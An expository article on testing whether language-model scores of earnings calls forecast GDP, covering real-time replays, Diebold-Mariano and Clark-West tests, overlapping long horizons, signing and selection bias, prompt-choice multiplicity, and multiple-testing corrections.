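Listed companies produce a little over a quarter of US GDP, according to figures cited by Jha and colleagues. These companies' sales include goods made abroad and inputs bought from other firms, whereas GDP counts only the value added within the country. Every firm-quarter counts equally in the sales regression, so a small software company influences the weights as much as a national retailer does.

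Sales are also measured in current dollars, while real GDP is adjusted for inflation. Firms that expect higher prices and wages tend to report higher sales, which may be why product prices, input prices and wages together have more than a quarter of the total weight. In a year of high inflation and weak real growth, these three scores could push the forecast in the wrong direction.

The appendix defines the sales variable as the change in the log of sales over total assets, from the quarter before the call to the quarter after it. A company that doubles both its sales and its assets therefore shows no growth on this measure, although its contribution to GDP may have doubled. The equation also has no term for the season, so the revenue score could get some of its weight from predictable seasonal changes, such as a retailer expecting more revenue before Christmas. Official GDP growth is seasonally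 adjusted to remove such changes.

A panel of sector GDP would be closer to national GDP than firm outcomes are. It would provide 19 outcomes a quarter in the right units. Researchers could also check whether weights estimated from sectors resemble those estimated from firms.

### Earlier data for the weights, all the data for the slope

The weighted score has two stages, and only the first, which estimates the weights, is restricted to earlier data. The weights for 2015, for example, use no data from 2016. In the second stage, Jha and colleagues relate the index to GDP by fitting a single regression to all the quarters. The slope of 0.185, the constant and the seven coefficients on the controls all depend on outcomes up to the end of the sample, so a forecaster in 2015 could not have known them. The R-squared values in the table therefore measure in-sample fit.

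The regression has nine coefficients, compared with 22 if all fourteen scores were entered separately. Still, eight useless predictors would produce an average R-squared of about 0.12 in 70 independent quarters, and the regression can also fit the two recessions after the fact.

Jha and colleagues report no forecast error for GDP in either the main tables or the appendices. The test they call out-of-sample uses company sales after the language model's training cutoff, and its result is also a regression fit. To test the weighted score in a real forecasting exercise, they would have to re-estimate the slope and the coefficients on the controls each quarter from earlier data, forecast the next outcome, and compare the errors with those of the same model without the score.

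## Testing the index on later data

Researchers usually test an index by forecasting from a series of past dates, using only the data that existed at each one. Economists call this a pseudo-out-of-sample test because the researchers already know the outcomes.

In *News media vs. FRED-MD for macroeconomic forecasting*, Ellingsen, Larsen and Thorsrud (2020) turned 22.5 million Dow Jones articles into 80 monthly series, each measuring how much of the news concerned one topic. They compared these series with FRED-MD, a standard collection of more than 100 monthly US indicators, as predictors of growth in GDP, consumption and investment. They fitted the first models to data from 1985 to 1995, then simulated forecasting from 1996 to early 2020.

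### The replay step by step

1. Fix the forecast date and the horizon. A quarter's national score is complete only after the quarter's last earnings call, so dating it to the middle of the quarter lets in later calls. The choice of documents can leak too. A transcript database that someone assembles today may lack firms that have since failed, and their calls were probably among the gloomier ones.

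2. Load the data vintage for that date, meaning the figures that statistical agencies had released by then. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps old vintages of US series in a database called ALFRED. Today's figures would bring in later revisions as well as quarters that had no estimate yet. Release delays also differ between series, so the latest rows have gaps. Ellingsen and colleagues filled each gap with the mean of the series up to that date. Where a series was missing from a vintage, they took it from the next vintage that had it and cut it off at the usual release delay, which gets the timing right but lets in some revisions.

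3. Compute and standardise the scores using past text only. A standard deviation from the full sample would build the slump of 2008 into the scores for 2006. A topic model, which learns its topics from the articles it processes, can leak in the same way. Ellingsen and colleagues therefore estimated their topics on articles up to the end of 1995 and never updated them. The disadvantage is that no topic can form around anything that first became news later. Language models that have already read about the outcomes are a harder case.

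4. Pair each past score with its outcome, drop every pair whose outcome was still unknown, and estimate the weights. At the end of June 2015, the latest GDP figure was for the first quarter. For growth up to four quarters ahead, the last usable score is therefore from the first quarter of 2014, and for 14 quarters ahead it is from the third quarter of 2011. A researcher who instead used all scores up to early 2015 would bring in GDP growth through 2018.

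5. Choose any penalty, number of factors, list of scores or window length from those same pairs. Running the whole replay with several settings and reporting the best one uses the test outcomes to build the model. Ellingsen and colleagues chose their lasso penalty by cross-validation, but they fixed the number of factors at three because this gave better results than an information criterion. If they judged that by the replay's errors, a forecaster in 1996 could not have made the same choice.

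6. Make the forecast, save it, move the date forward and repeat steps 2 to 5. Information leaks in if the researcher later repairs the record, for example by dropping a wild forecast for 2020.

7. Compare the saved forecasts of the index and the benchmark with the outcomes on the same dates. Both need the same data vintages, and the researcher should decide beforehand which release of GDP counts as the outcome. Ellingsen and colleagues used the final vintage, which is harmless as long as it plays no part in the earlier steps.

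Combining forecasts needs the same care. Ellingsen and colleagues first compared the best news-based model with the best indicator-based one, picking both after they had seen the errors. They then combined six models with weights that used only earlier errors:

$$w_{t,h}=\arg\min_{w}\sum_{r=1}^{t-h}\left(y_{r+h}-w'\hat y_{r+h}\right)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_k\ge 0,\ \ \sum_k w_k=1$$

The last outcome in this sum is $y_t$, so $t$ must be the latest quarter with a GDP figure. If $t$ were the current quarter, the weights used to forecast that quarter would depend on its outcome. For forecasts made in the first month of a quarter, the news-based models received more than half of the weight for GDP over most of the period, so their advantage did not come only from choosing the best models after the outcomes were known.

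The firm-level weights of Jha and colleagues roughly satisfy step 4 if the forecaster waits until the end of quarter $t$, when most companies have reported their sales for quarter $t-1$. But the paper's GDP figures come from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database of current figures, so a replay of the GDP regression would need older vintages of both the outcomes and the lagged growth rates.

### Expanding and rolling windows

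An expanding window keeps all past data as it adds new quarters. A rolling window has a fixed length and drops the oldest quarter when it adds a new one. In *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, Hansen and Timmermann (2012) note that the expanding window uses the data most efficiently if the environment is stationary. A rolling window can do better when the true weights change, but this depends on how many weights the researcher estimates.

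In the earlier example, the true weight drops from 0.6 to 0 halfway through the data, with 40 quarters on each side, a standardised score and an error variance of 1. With an expanding window, the estimated weight is about 0.3, which raises the expected squared forecast error by about a tenth. A rolling window of 40 quarters covers only the quarters after the drop and raises the error by 3 percent. If the regression also includes 13 useless scores, the expanding window raises the error by about a third and the rolling window by 60 percent. The expanding window does better in this case because the old data, although misleading about the first score, help to estimate the other 13 weights as close to zero.

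Inoue, Jin and Rossi, in *Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, developed a method for choosing the window length when relations change. Their example is whether to forecast inflation in 2014 from the last 30 years of data or the last 10. In a replay, the researcher has to make this choice in step 5 and repeat it at every forecast date.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

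An index may have smaller errors than the benchmark by luck. In 1995 Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed a simple test for this. For each forecast, subtract the squared error of the index from that of the benchmark:

$$d_t = e_{B,t}^2 - e_{I,t}^2$$

Then divide the mean of these differences over $P$ forecasts by its standard error:

$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/P}},\qquad \hat\omega^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j$$

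Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of $d_t$, and $\hat\gamma_j$ is its covariance with its own value $j$ quarters earlier. The sum stops at $h-1$ because, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains, the errors of ideal forecasts $h$ periods ahead are correlated over at most $h-1$ periods. If the two forecasts are equally accurate on average, the statistic is approximately standard normal in large samples.

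If the differences in squared error for 36 one-quarter-ahead forecasts have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 2/6, or 0.33, and the test statistic is 1.5, which is below the usual critical value of 1.96. If the same mean comes entirely from one recession quarter, in which the index reduced the squared error by 18, the statistic is about 1. It would still be about 1 if the reduction were 180, because a larger reduction raises the mean and the standard error in the same proportion. An index that is useful only in rare downturns is therefore very unlikely to pass this test in a short replay. Testing it only on recessions would not solve the problem, since an index that forecast a recession every quarter would also do well.

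*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, also describes a correction for small samples. The usual version, by David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold, multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{P+1-2h+h(h-1)/P}{P}}$$

and takes critical values from a t-distribution. With 36 forecasts, the factor is 0.90 for outcomes that span four quarters and 0.60 for outcomes that span 15. The choice of variance estimator matters as well. *Forecaster's Dilemma* compares two common ones and notes that one tends to give larger variances and therefore smaller test statistics. A researcher who tries both and reports the larger statistic is again choosing after the fact.

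### When the benchmark is a special case of the index

The Diebold-Mariano test suits the comparison of news with economic indicators because neither model is a special case of the other. But the benchmark for a text index is often a special case of the index model, and economists call such models nested. For example, a regression on a constant and 14 scores reduces to the historical mean when the weights on the scores are all zero.

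If the scores are useless, the two models' forecasts become identical as the estimation window grows. The difference in their squared errors then shrinks to zero, and its variance may too. *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* (2023) calls this problem "variance degeneracy". The test statistic then no longer has a normal distribution, even in large samples.

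In small samples there is also a bias against the larger model, because estimating useless weights adds noise to its forecasts. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, correct for this noise by subtracting the squared gap between the two forecasts from the index's squared error:

$$f_t=e_{B,t}^2-\left[e_{I,t}^2-(\hat y_{B,t}-\hat y_{I,t})^2\right]$$

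In the earlier example of 14 useless scores and 72 quarters, the index's squared error is on average 25 percent larger than the historical mean's. The average squared gap between the two forecasts equals this extra error, so the adjustment removes it and the mean of $f_t$ is zero. The researcher divides the mean of $f_t$ by its standard error and rejects equal accuracy at the 10 percent level if the result exceeds 1.282, or at the 5 percent level if it exceeds 1.645.

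Clark and West ran 48 sets of simulations in which the extra predictors were useless, so a test at the 10 percent level should reject 10 percent of the time. The median rejection rate was below 1 percent without the adjustment and about 8 percent with it. The unadjusted test will therefore miss many useful indices.

The normal critical values are still an approximation. In *Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy and Encompassing for Nested Models*, Clark and McCracken (1999) studied the distributions these statistics actually follow. The critical values depend on the number of extra predictors, the number of forecasts relative to the length of the first estimation window, and whether the window expands or rolls. Clark and West checked 400 sets of these critical values and found that, for forecasts one period ahead with errors of constant variance, using 1.282 nearly always gives a false-positive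 rate between 5 and 10 percent. Clark and McCracken later extended the theory to longer horizons. At those horizons, Clark and West found that a bootstrap, which simulates the critical values from resampled data, works distinctly better in small samples.

An index can pass the Clark-West test and still forecast worse than the benchmark. Suppose the benchmark has a mean squared error of 4.0, the index has 4.1, and the mean squared gap between their forecasts is 0.5. The adjusted difference is 4.0 − (4.1 − 0.5) = 0.4. With a standard error of 0.2, the statistic is 2, which is significant evidence that the scores contain information about growth. But the out-of-sample R-squared is −0.025, because errors in the weights increase the forecast error by more than that information reduces it. This is likely to happen with 14 scores and a true R-squared of 0.10, which is below the break-even value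 of 0.20.

Researchers therefore need to decide which hypothesis they are testing. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, distinguish two approaches. Kenneth West's approach compares how accurate the models would be with their true coefficients. This is the approach for deciding whether earnings calls contain information about GDP. Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White's approach compares the forecasts actually made, including the errors in the weights, so it is the one needed for deciding whether to use an index. It requires a window of limited length, such as a rolling one, so that estimation error does not vanish, and it then allows the ordinary statistic even for nested models.

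Comparing estimated weights with equal weights raises the same difficulty, because the regression can also produce equal weights. In simulations by Frazier and colleagues, a test at the 5 percent level almost never rejected the null hypothesis when the fixed weights were the best. The test statistic did not follow the normal distribution that researchers usually assume.

Newer tests are designed to avoid special tables. *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* (2020) averages the two models' errors over periods that only partly overlap, so the difference keeps some variance and has a normal distribution. *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* (Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga, 2026) uses averages over short rolling stretches of the replay. This test keeps its false-positive rate even if the researcher doesn't know how the forecasters estimated their models,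 so it is useful for comparing an index with a commercial or survey forecast.

### Encompassing: does the index add to a survey?

An index does not have to beat a survey to be worth having, because its errors may partly offset the survey's. To test for this, regress the survey's errors on the gap between the two forecasts:

$$y_{t+h}-\hat y_{S,t}=\lambda\,(\hat y_{I,t}-\hat y_{S,t})+\varepsilon_{t+h}$$

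The coefficient $\lambda$ is the best weight on the index when the survey gets weight $1-\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is zero, the survey encompasses the index, meaning the index adds nothing to the survey.

Suppose the survey has a mean squared error of 1.0 and the index has 1.5, both are unbiased, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. Then $\lambda$ is 0.34, and the combination has a mean squared error of 0.83. The index's mean squared error is 50 percent higher than the survey's, but combining the two gives one 17 percent lower than the survey's. If the correlation were 0.82, $\lambda$ would be about zero, and adding the index would bring almost no improvement over the survey alone.

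The same method tests whether the scores add predictive information to existing indicators. The benchmark is a regression on the indicators alone, and the larger model adds the scores. Clark and West showed that their adjusted difference equals twice the average of $e_B(e_B-e_I)$, the quantity used in encompassing tests, so their test is also an encompassing test.

Jha and colleagues ran an in-sample version of this test when they combined their single economy score with the Survey of Professional Forecasters in a regression. The score had a t-statistic of 2.91 and the survey 0.12. The survey's respondents made their forecasts before the outcomes existed, so a fair comparison would compute each index forecast only from earlier data before estimating $\lambda$. It should also compute the survey's growth forecasts from the GDP figures respondents had, because later changes in the base year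 can shift the level of real GDP by several percent.

### A 14-quarter horizon with fewer than five separate spans

The weighted index of Jha and colleagues is significant up to 14 quarters ahead, where it has a t-statistic of 3.32 with 57 observations. The strength of this evidence depends on what the outcome measures. Their general definition is the log of real GDP in quarter $t+n$ relative to quarter $t-1$, so at this horizon each outcome covers 15 quarters of growth. The R-squared of 0.79 is consistent with this definition, since it would be implausibly high for growth in a single quarter three and a half years away.

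The numbers of observations imply that the scores run from the third quarter of 2006 to the third quarter of 2020, and that the outcomes end in the first quarter of 2024. The sample therefore covers 71 quarters of growth, or fewer than five non-overlapping 15-quarter spans (71/15 = 4.7), from which the regression estimates nine coefficients. The collapse of GDP in the second quarter of 2020 is part of 15 of the 57 outcomes.

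The outcome also includes growth in the current quarter and the near future. If the sample and the controls stay the same, the slope for growth over several quarters is the sum of the slopes for each quarter. The reported slope is 0.306 at three quarters and 0.183 at twelve. The samples differ somewhat, but these figures suggest that the index predicts growth over the first few quarters and little or nothing after that. A clearer test of long-range forecasting would measure growth only from quarter $t+4$ onward, leaving out the growth that the index predicts at short horizons.

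Jha and colleagues used Newey-West standard errors with two lags. This method allows for correlation between nearby observations by adding their weighted covariances to the variance. With two lags, the weights are 2/3 for neighbouring quarters, 1/3 for quarters two apart, and zero beyond that, even though two outcomes that start ten quarters apart share five quarters of growth.

The overlap matters most when the score is persistent. *Long-Horizon Return Predictability from Realized Volatility in Pure-Jump Point Processes* (2022) reviews evidence that adding up an autocorrelated predictor over overlapping periods makes it more persistent still, and spurious long-run predictability more likely. The earnings-call index is not itself such a sum, but its outcomes are. Suppose the index follows a first-order autoregression with coefficient $\phi$, and quarterly growth is unpredictable. In large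 samples, overlap multiplies the variance of the slope by

$$1+2\sum_{j=1}^{14}\phi^j\left(1-\frac{j}{15}\right)$$

while two lags capture only

$$1+2\left[\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{14}{15}\,\phi+\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{13}{15}\,\phi^2\right]$$

| Persistence of the index, $\phi$ | Full variance factor | Factor with two lags | Corrected t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.32 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.67 |
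| 0.7 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.26 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 2.6 | 1.74 |

The persistence that matters is that of the part of the index the controls don't explain, and Jha and colleagues don't report it. The correction also overstates significance, because it assumes a large sample and there are only 57 observations. So the t-statistic of 3.32 is probably too high, but the table alone doesn't show whether the result is significant.

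One alternative is to use more lags. *Skewness Dispersion and Stock Market Returns* (2026) uses one lag fewer than the number of months each outcome covers, which here would mean 14 lags. With a persistence of 0.7, this would bring the standard error within about 7 percent of the correct value in a large sample. But with 57 observations, the estimated covariances at long lags are very noisy. Clark and McCracken report in a survey that choosing the variance estimator carefully improves tests at long horizons.

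The same stock-market paper also estimates its regressions on non-overlapping outcomes by using only every $h$-th month. This removes the correlation caused by overlap, but it would leave the earnings-call index with at most four observations, too few to estimate nine coefficients.

A third option is to simulate the critical values. *The Reconfiguration Premium* (2026) did this for a persistent predictor of overlapping outcomes. It generated artificial outcomes and predictors with the same persistence as the real ones, but with no relation between the predictor and later outcomes, and ran the same regressions on them. The 5 percent critical values ranged from 2.13 to 2.73 across horizons, compared with the usual 1.96. A similar simulation for the earnings-call index would estimate how often a useless score reaches 3.32 in 57 observations with two lags. This can correct the false-positive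 rate, but the data would still contain the same number of separate spans.

A replay would hardly help at this horizon. If the first estimation window needs 40 pairs of scores and known outcomes, the first possible forecast date is the first quarter of 2020. Only three forecasts would have outcomes by early 2024, and those outcomes would share 13 of their 15 quarters.

### What replays give up

Short samples are also a problem for replays at shorter horizons. Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, challenged the common view that a significant in-sample result is probably spurious if it disappears in a replay. An in-sample test with the right critical values already accounts for the fit that useless predictors produce by chance. With 14 scores and 72 independent quarters, for example, useless scores produce an R-squared of 0.20 on average, but a standard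 F-test requires one above about 0.31 for significance at the 5 percent level.

A replay loses information because it uses the early quarters only for estimation. If a score has a true R-squared of 0.10, an ordinary t-test would detect the relationship about 81 percent of the time with 72 independent quarters, but only about 52 percent of the time with the last 36 alone. A replay differs somewhat from a test on the last 36 quarters, but it loses power for the same reason. In Inoue and Kilian's calculations for a single persistent predictor, in-sample tests had more power than every replay test they considered. This held whichever share of the sample they used for the first estimates, from 30 to 70 percent. One-sided in-sample tests had the most power because they can use the expected direction of the relationship, for example that higher revenue expectations should go with higher growth.

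Replays don't protect against repeated attempts either, because a researcher who has seen the errors can run another replay with a different set of scores. Inoue and Kilian conclude that both kinds of test need stricter critical values after such a search (see the next section).

Inoue and Kilian also argue that full-sample tests are better at detecting a relation that held for only part of the period. This can be a disadvantage for a forecaster. If hiring plans predicted growth until 2012 but not since, a full-sample test may correctly find a relation that is of no use today. Inoue and Kilian accept that replays suit some real-time forecasting problems, and note that their results are for large samples.

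The loss of power has an exact form in a simple case. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, showed that common replay statistics are equivalent in large samples to conventional in-sample ones. Take an expanding window, forecasts one period ahead and a single extra slope whose true value is zero. Let $\rho$ be the share of the sample before the first forecast. Their 2012 paper gives the distribution of the total gain in squared error, divided by the error variance, as

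$$\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\left(Z_1^2-Z_2^2\right)+\ln\rho$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables. If the replay starts halfway through the sample, the average is $\ln 0.5$, or −0.69, because the estimated slope adds error. The 5 percent critical value is about 1.6, so in a replay of 36 quarters an out-of-sample R-squared of just 0.04 would be significant. Francis Diebold concluded from these results that, at least in such settings, comparing models by replay costs a lot of power and brings no extra benefit.

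The researcher can also exploit the choice of starting date. Hansen and Timmermann calculated that if someone tries every split between 10 and 90 percent of the sample and reports the most significant result, a test at the 5 percent level finds a useless predictor significant about 15 percent of the time. Searching only between 80 and 90 percent still gives a rate above 10 percent. False positives are most likely when few quarters remain for testing, and power is greatest when the replay starts early. For a text index, estimating 14 weights requires a reasonably long first window, which limits how early the replay can start.

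One test uses the smallest p-value over all the splits of the data but compares it with a stricter threshold. To keep the false-positive rate at 5 percent despite the search over splits, the test requires a smallest p-value of around 1 percent or less. The stricter threshold means that the test misses some real but weak relations. A researcher who commits to one early split in advance avoids this problem, but readers have to trust that there was no search.

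The length of a rolling window creates a similar problem. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, warn that a test using a single window length may miss a real relation, while trying several lengths and reporting the best result produces false positives. Their tests evaluate the forecasts over a wide range of window lengths together, so a significant result does not depend on one convenient length. However, it does not show which length to use for the next forecast.

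Using replays to choose a model is also inefficient. Keisuke Hirano and Jonathan Wright traced this to the way these methods split the data, and Diebold (2017) highlights their finding that bagging can remove much of the inefficiency. Bagging means drawing many artificial samples from the data, choosing and estimating a model on each, and averaging the forecasts. When scores overlap, as revenue and hiring do, the averaged forecast would usually use both, even if each sample selected only one.

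## Counting the attempts behind a significant index

A test at the 5 percent level gives a useless score a one-in-twenty chance of looking significant. With 14 independent useless scores, the chance that at least one looks significant is 51 percent. Researchers who report only the best score introduce selection bias, and most readers know to watch for it.

Signing bias, which is less familiar, arises when researchers keep all 14 scores but use the test data to decide whether each one should raise or lower the forecast. Every score then appears to help a little, and these apparent gains add up to a large one in the combined index. Choosing the sizes of the weights from the same data makes the bias worse.

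### Significant results from random numbers

Novy-Marx (2015), in *Backtesting Strategies Based on Multiple Signals*, demonstrated signing bias with US stock returns from 1993 to 2014. He assigned random signals to every stock and built portfolios that bought stocks with high signals and sold stocks with low ones. He then picked signals whose portfolios had t-statistics close to 1, reversed the ones that had lost money, and added the signals together. Combining five such signals raised the average t-statistic of the combined signal above 1.96, as did combining two signals with t-statistics of 1.5. The portfolios' past gains add up while their independent noise partly cancels, so the t-statistic grows almost in proportion to the square root of the number of signals.

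In *Testing strategies based on multiple signals*, Novy-Marx (2016) added selection to the experiment. He generated 100,000 sets of random signals for each case and combined the best few in each set. The table shows the t-statistic that only 5 percent of these useless combinations exceeded when the signals had equal weights. It also shows how many single signals, under Novy-Marx's theoretical model, a researcher would have to try for the best one to be equally biased.

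| Signals kept ($k$) | Signals tried ($n$) | 5 percent critical t-statistic | Equivalent number of single signals | $n^k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | almost 3.5 | 73 | 100 |
| 3 | 20 | above 4 | 1,780 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 40 | 5 | 98,500 | 2,560,000 |

For the best three of 20, the t-statistics averaged about 3.15 with a standard deviation of 0.56, so about 98 percent of these useless portfolios would have passed the usual threshold of 1.96.

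Picking the best three signals from 20 amounts to searching all 1,140 possible trios, each with several combinations of signs. Novy-Marx's rule is that combining the best $k$ of $n$ signals is almost as biased as picking the single best of $n^k$. The last two columns show that $n^k$ is an upper limit, and a loose one when $k$ is large. The rule is still useful because critical values rise slowly with the number of attempts. The best of 8,000 ($20^3$) signals needs a t-statistic of about 4.5, compared with 4.2 for the best of 1,780.

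The experiments also suggest a way to spot selection. With equal weights, past performance looks best when the researcher drops roughly the weaker half of the signals, so if all the components of an index look strong, the researcher may have dropped weaker ones. The 14 scores of Jha and colleagues include two with weights close to zero, demand and the cost of capital, which is mild evidence that nobody pruned the list for performance.

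### Fourteen useless scores

Novy-Marx also derives the size of both biases for signals whose portfolios have uncorrelated returns and equal volatility. Let $t_k$ be the t-statistic of signal $k$ on its own. If the researcher sets every sign to match the past, the combined t-statistics for equal weights and for weights proportional to past performance are

$$t_{\text{equal}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}|t_k|,\qquad t_{\text{weighted}}=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n}t_k^2}$$

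For useless signals, each $t_k$ is a draw from a standard normal distribution, and its absolute value averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.80. With 14 signals, the expected value of $t_{\text{equal}}$ is $0.80\sqrt{14}$, or about 3.0. The square of $t_{\text{weighted}}$ has a chi-squared distribution with 14 degrees of freedom, which exceeds 23.7 5 percent of the time, so the 5 percent critical value for $t_{\text{weighted}}$ is $\sqrt{23.7}$, or about 4.9.

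| Index built from 14 useless scores | Average absolute t-statistic | Share above 1.96 | 5 percent critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score, chosen in advance | 0.8 | 5% | 1.96 |
| The best single score | 2.0 | 51% | 2.9 |
| All 14, equal weights, signs from the data | 3.0 | 96% | 4.0 |
| All 14, weights proportional to performance | 3.7 | over 99% | 4.9 |

Keeping every score does not prevent bias, since the last two indices keep them all and are the most biased. Selection would add to the bias. If the researcher had started with 28 useless scores and kept the best 14, the average t-statistic with equal weights would be about 4.8 instead of 3.0.

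### Why the numbers carry over only in part

Novy-Marx drew his signals independently, whereas text scores from the same earnings calls overlap. If 14 scores were nearly identical, they would almost always have the same sign, and their signed average would behave like a single score, with a critical value near 1.96.

Overlap does not protect least-squares weights in this way. With 14 useless scores, they still produce the average R-squared of 0.20 from the earlier calculation. A researcher who then regressed growth on the finished index, as if its weights had been fixed beforehand, would typically get a t-statistic of about 4.1.

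If the researcher sets the signs by economic reasoning before seeing the outcomes, the signs cannot fit noise in those outcomes. However, GDP regressions have few observations, persistent errors and extreme quarters such as those of 2020, which can all raise the true critical values. Even with stock returns, Novy-Marx's simulated critical values were slightly higher than those from his formulas, because real returns have more extreme values and changing volatility.

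Jha and colleagues learned their weights from earlier company sales without using GDP, so the weights do not create signing bias in the GDP regression. The usual critical value for a single slope then applies, apart from complications due to serial correlation and overlapping outcomes. Researchers can still introduce selection bias through any choice they make after seeing GDP results, such as which questions to ask, which controls to include or which horizons to report.

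### How research choices multiply

To build and test a text index, researchers have to choose a prompt, a language model, a source of text, a rule for turning answers into scores, a target, a horizon, an estimation window, a set of controls and a benchmark. With two reasonable options for each of the nine, there are $2^9$, or 512, possible versions. If none of them had any predictive value, an average of about 26 would be significant at the 5 percent level. The versions share most of their data, so their results are not independent, but the chance that at least one is significant would still be well above 5 percent.

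Researchers do not have to run all 512 versions for this to matter. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in *The garden of forking paths* (2013) that multiple comparisons can be a problem even without a deliberate search. Suppose a researcher drops 2020 after seeing that the index missed that year's recession. If the index had predicted the recession, the researcher would have kept 2020 and run a different test. The reported result is then one of several that could have appeared, even though the researcher ran only one regression.

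Published tables can also contain many tests. Ardia and colleagues added newspaper sentiment to forecasts of industrial production. Their main results table covers five horizons, four periods, two error measures and two pairs of models, which makes 80 comparisons. If text never helped and each test had the correct error rate, four of them would be significant at the 5 percent level on average. Another table compares the full method with four simpler ways of averaging the text series, which adds 80 more comparisons.

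These tests are strongly dependent because the full period contains the other three periods, both error measures use the same forecasts, and nine-month growth makes up most of twelve-month growth. This dependence leaves the average at four false positives but makes them cluster, so many samples would have none and a few would have a dozen or more.

The significant results cluster mostly at nine and twelve months. A real long-horizon effect would produce this pattern, but so would one lucky stretch of data that affects many cells of the table. Ardia and colleagues mark which comparisons are significant at the 5 percent level but do not give the p-values, so readers cannot apply a correction themselves.

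### Prompts and models as attempts

Language models make it much easier to try another version, because researchers can rescore an entire archive by changing a sentence in the prompt. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, tested the effect of such changes on financial headlines from 2019. They had five OpenAI models label each headline as good, bad or neutral news for the company, using nine prompts that differed in the answer format, in the role they assigned to the model, such as an expert in finance, and in whether they told it to think carefully. They then regressed stock returns over the next one, five and ten days on each of the 45 sets of labels. The estimated relation between news and returns varied widely in size, and even its direction differed across many combinations of model and prompt.

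Ludwig and colleagues suggest labelling a small random sample by hand and using it to estimate and remove the errors in the model's labels. In simulations with congressional bills, hand-labelling 250 of 5,000 bills was enough to make the estimates nearly unbiased. After this correction, every combination of prompt and model gives an estimate of the same quantity, so researchers have less to gain from trying many of them.

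The correction is for researchers who want to measure what a text expresses. A forecasting score can predict GDP without matching a human reading of the text, and for forecasts Ludwig and colleagues require only that the model has not trained on the test data. A forecaster who meets that requirement but tries 45 versions still has to account for all of them.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,361 hypotheses with labels from 18 models and several prompts per task, and compared each result with the one from human labels. In 94.4 percent of the cases where human labels showed no significant effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Where human labels did show a significant effect, at least one combination produced a significant effect in the opposite direction in 68.3 percent of cases.

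Even without deliberate searching, a researcher who picked one reasonable combination at random would have reached the wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time with the best models, averaged over hypotheses with and without a true effect. Missed effects were more common than false ones, and the error rate approached 70 percent for p-values near 0.05. Differences in prompt design explained less than 1 percent of the variation in the risk of error, so careful wording offered little protection. Choosing among prompts after seeing the results could still produce almost any conclusion.

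More recent models seem to do better. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three human coders label texts from 14 political science studies using the same instructions. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with one another. The models mostly disagreed with one another on texts that also divided the humans, and clearer instructions reduced the disagreement.

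Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the texts and the coding rules. Such ambiguity probably doesn't explain most of the errors that Baumann and colleagues found, since they had removed texts on which their annotators disagreed. They also used older models (the newest from OpenAI were versions of GPT-4o), so some of the risk they measured may no longer exist. But ambiguity is a serious problem when scoring economic expectations. For example, the airline's report about premium seats got the highest economy score, and how such cases are scored depends on the prompt.

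Trying several prompts may not produce a better one. Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, found that a little extra context improved classification most, while further context brought small gains and sometimes lowered accuracy. The effects differed between models and tasks. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), neither of two alternative prompts systematically improved forecasts across models. If prompts differ little in true accuracy, the one that performs best over 72 quarters probably does so by chance.

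These studies concern individual texts, stock returns and experiments, and the results may differ for a national index. Errors that are independent across 2,000 calls largely cancel in the quarterly average. If one prompt makes the model score every call as more pessimistic by the same small amount, only the constant in the forecasting equation changes. The choice of prompt matters more if the difference between prompts varies over the business cycle, for instance because one prompt leads the model to score cautious legal wording as pessimism and lawyers add more such wording in recessions.

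### Correcting for many tests

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For the 80 comparisons of Ardia and colleagues, a p-value would have to be below 0.05/80, or about 0.0006, to count as significant. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5 percent or less, however the tests depend on one another. Holm (1979) gave a less strict method with the same guarantee. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by that number minus one, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is not below its threshold.

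Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg (1995) proposed controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. With $m$ tests, their method finds the highest rank $i$ at which the $i$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05\,i/m$, and treats every result up to that rank as significant. The table applies all three methods to invented p-values for eight scores.

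| Score | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| Hiring | 0.004 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| Investment | 0.008 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| Demand | 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| Wages | 0.030 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| Production | 0.041 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| Credit | 0.200 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
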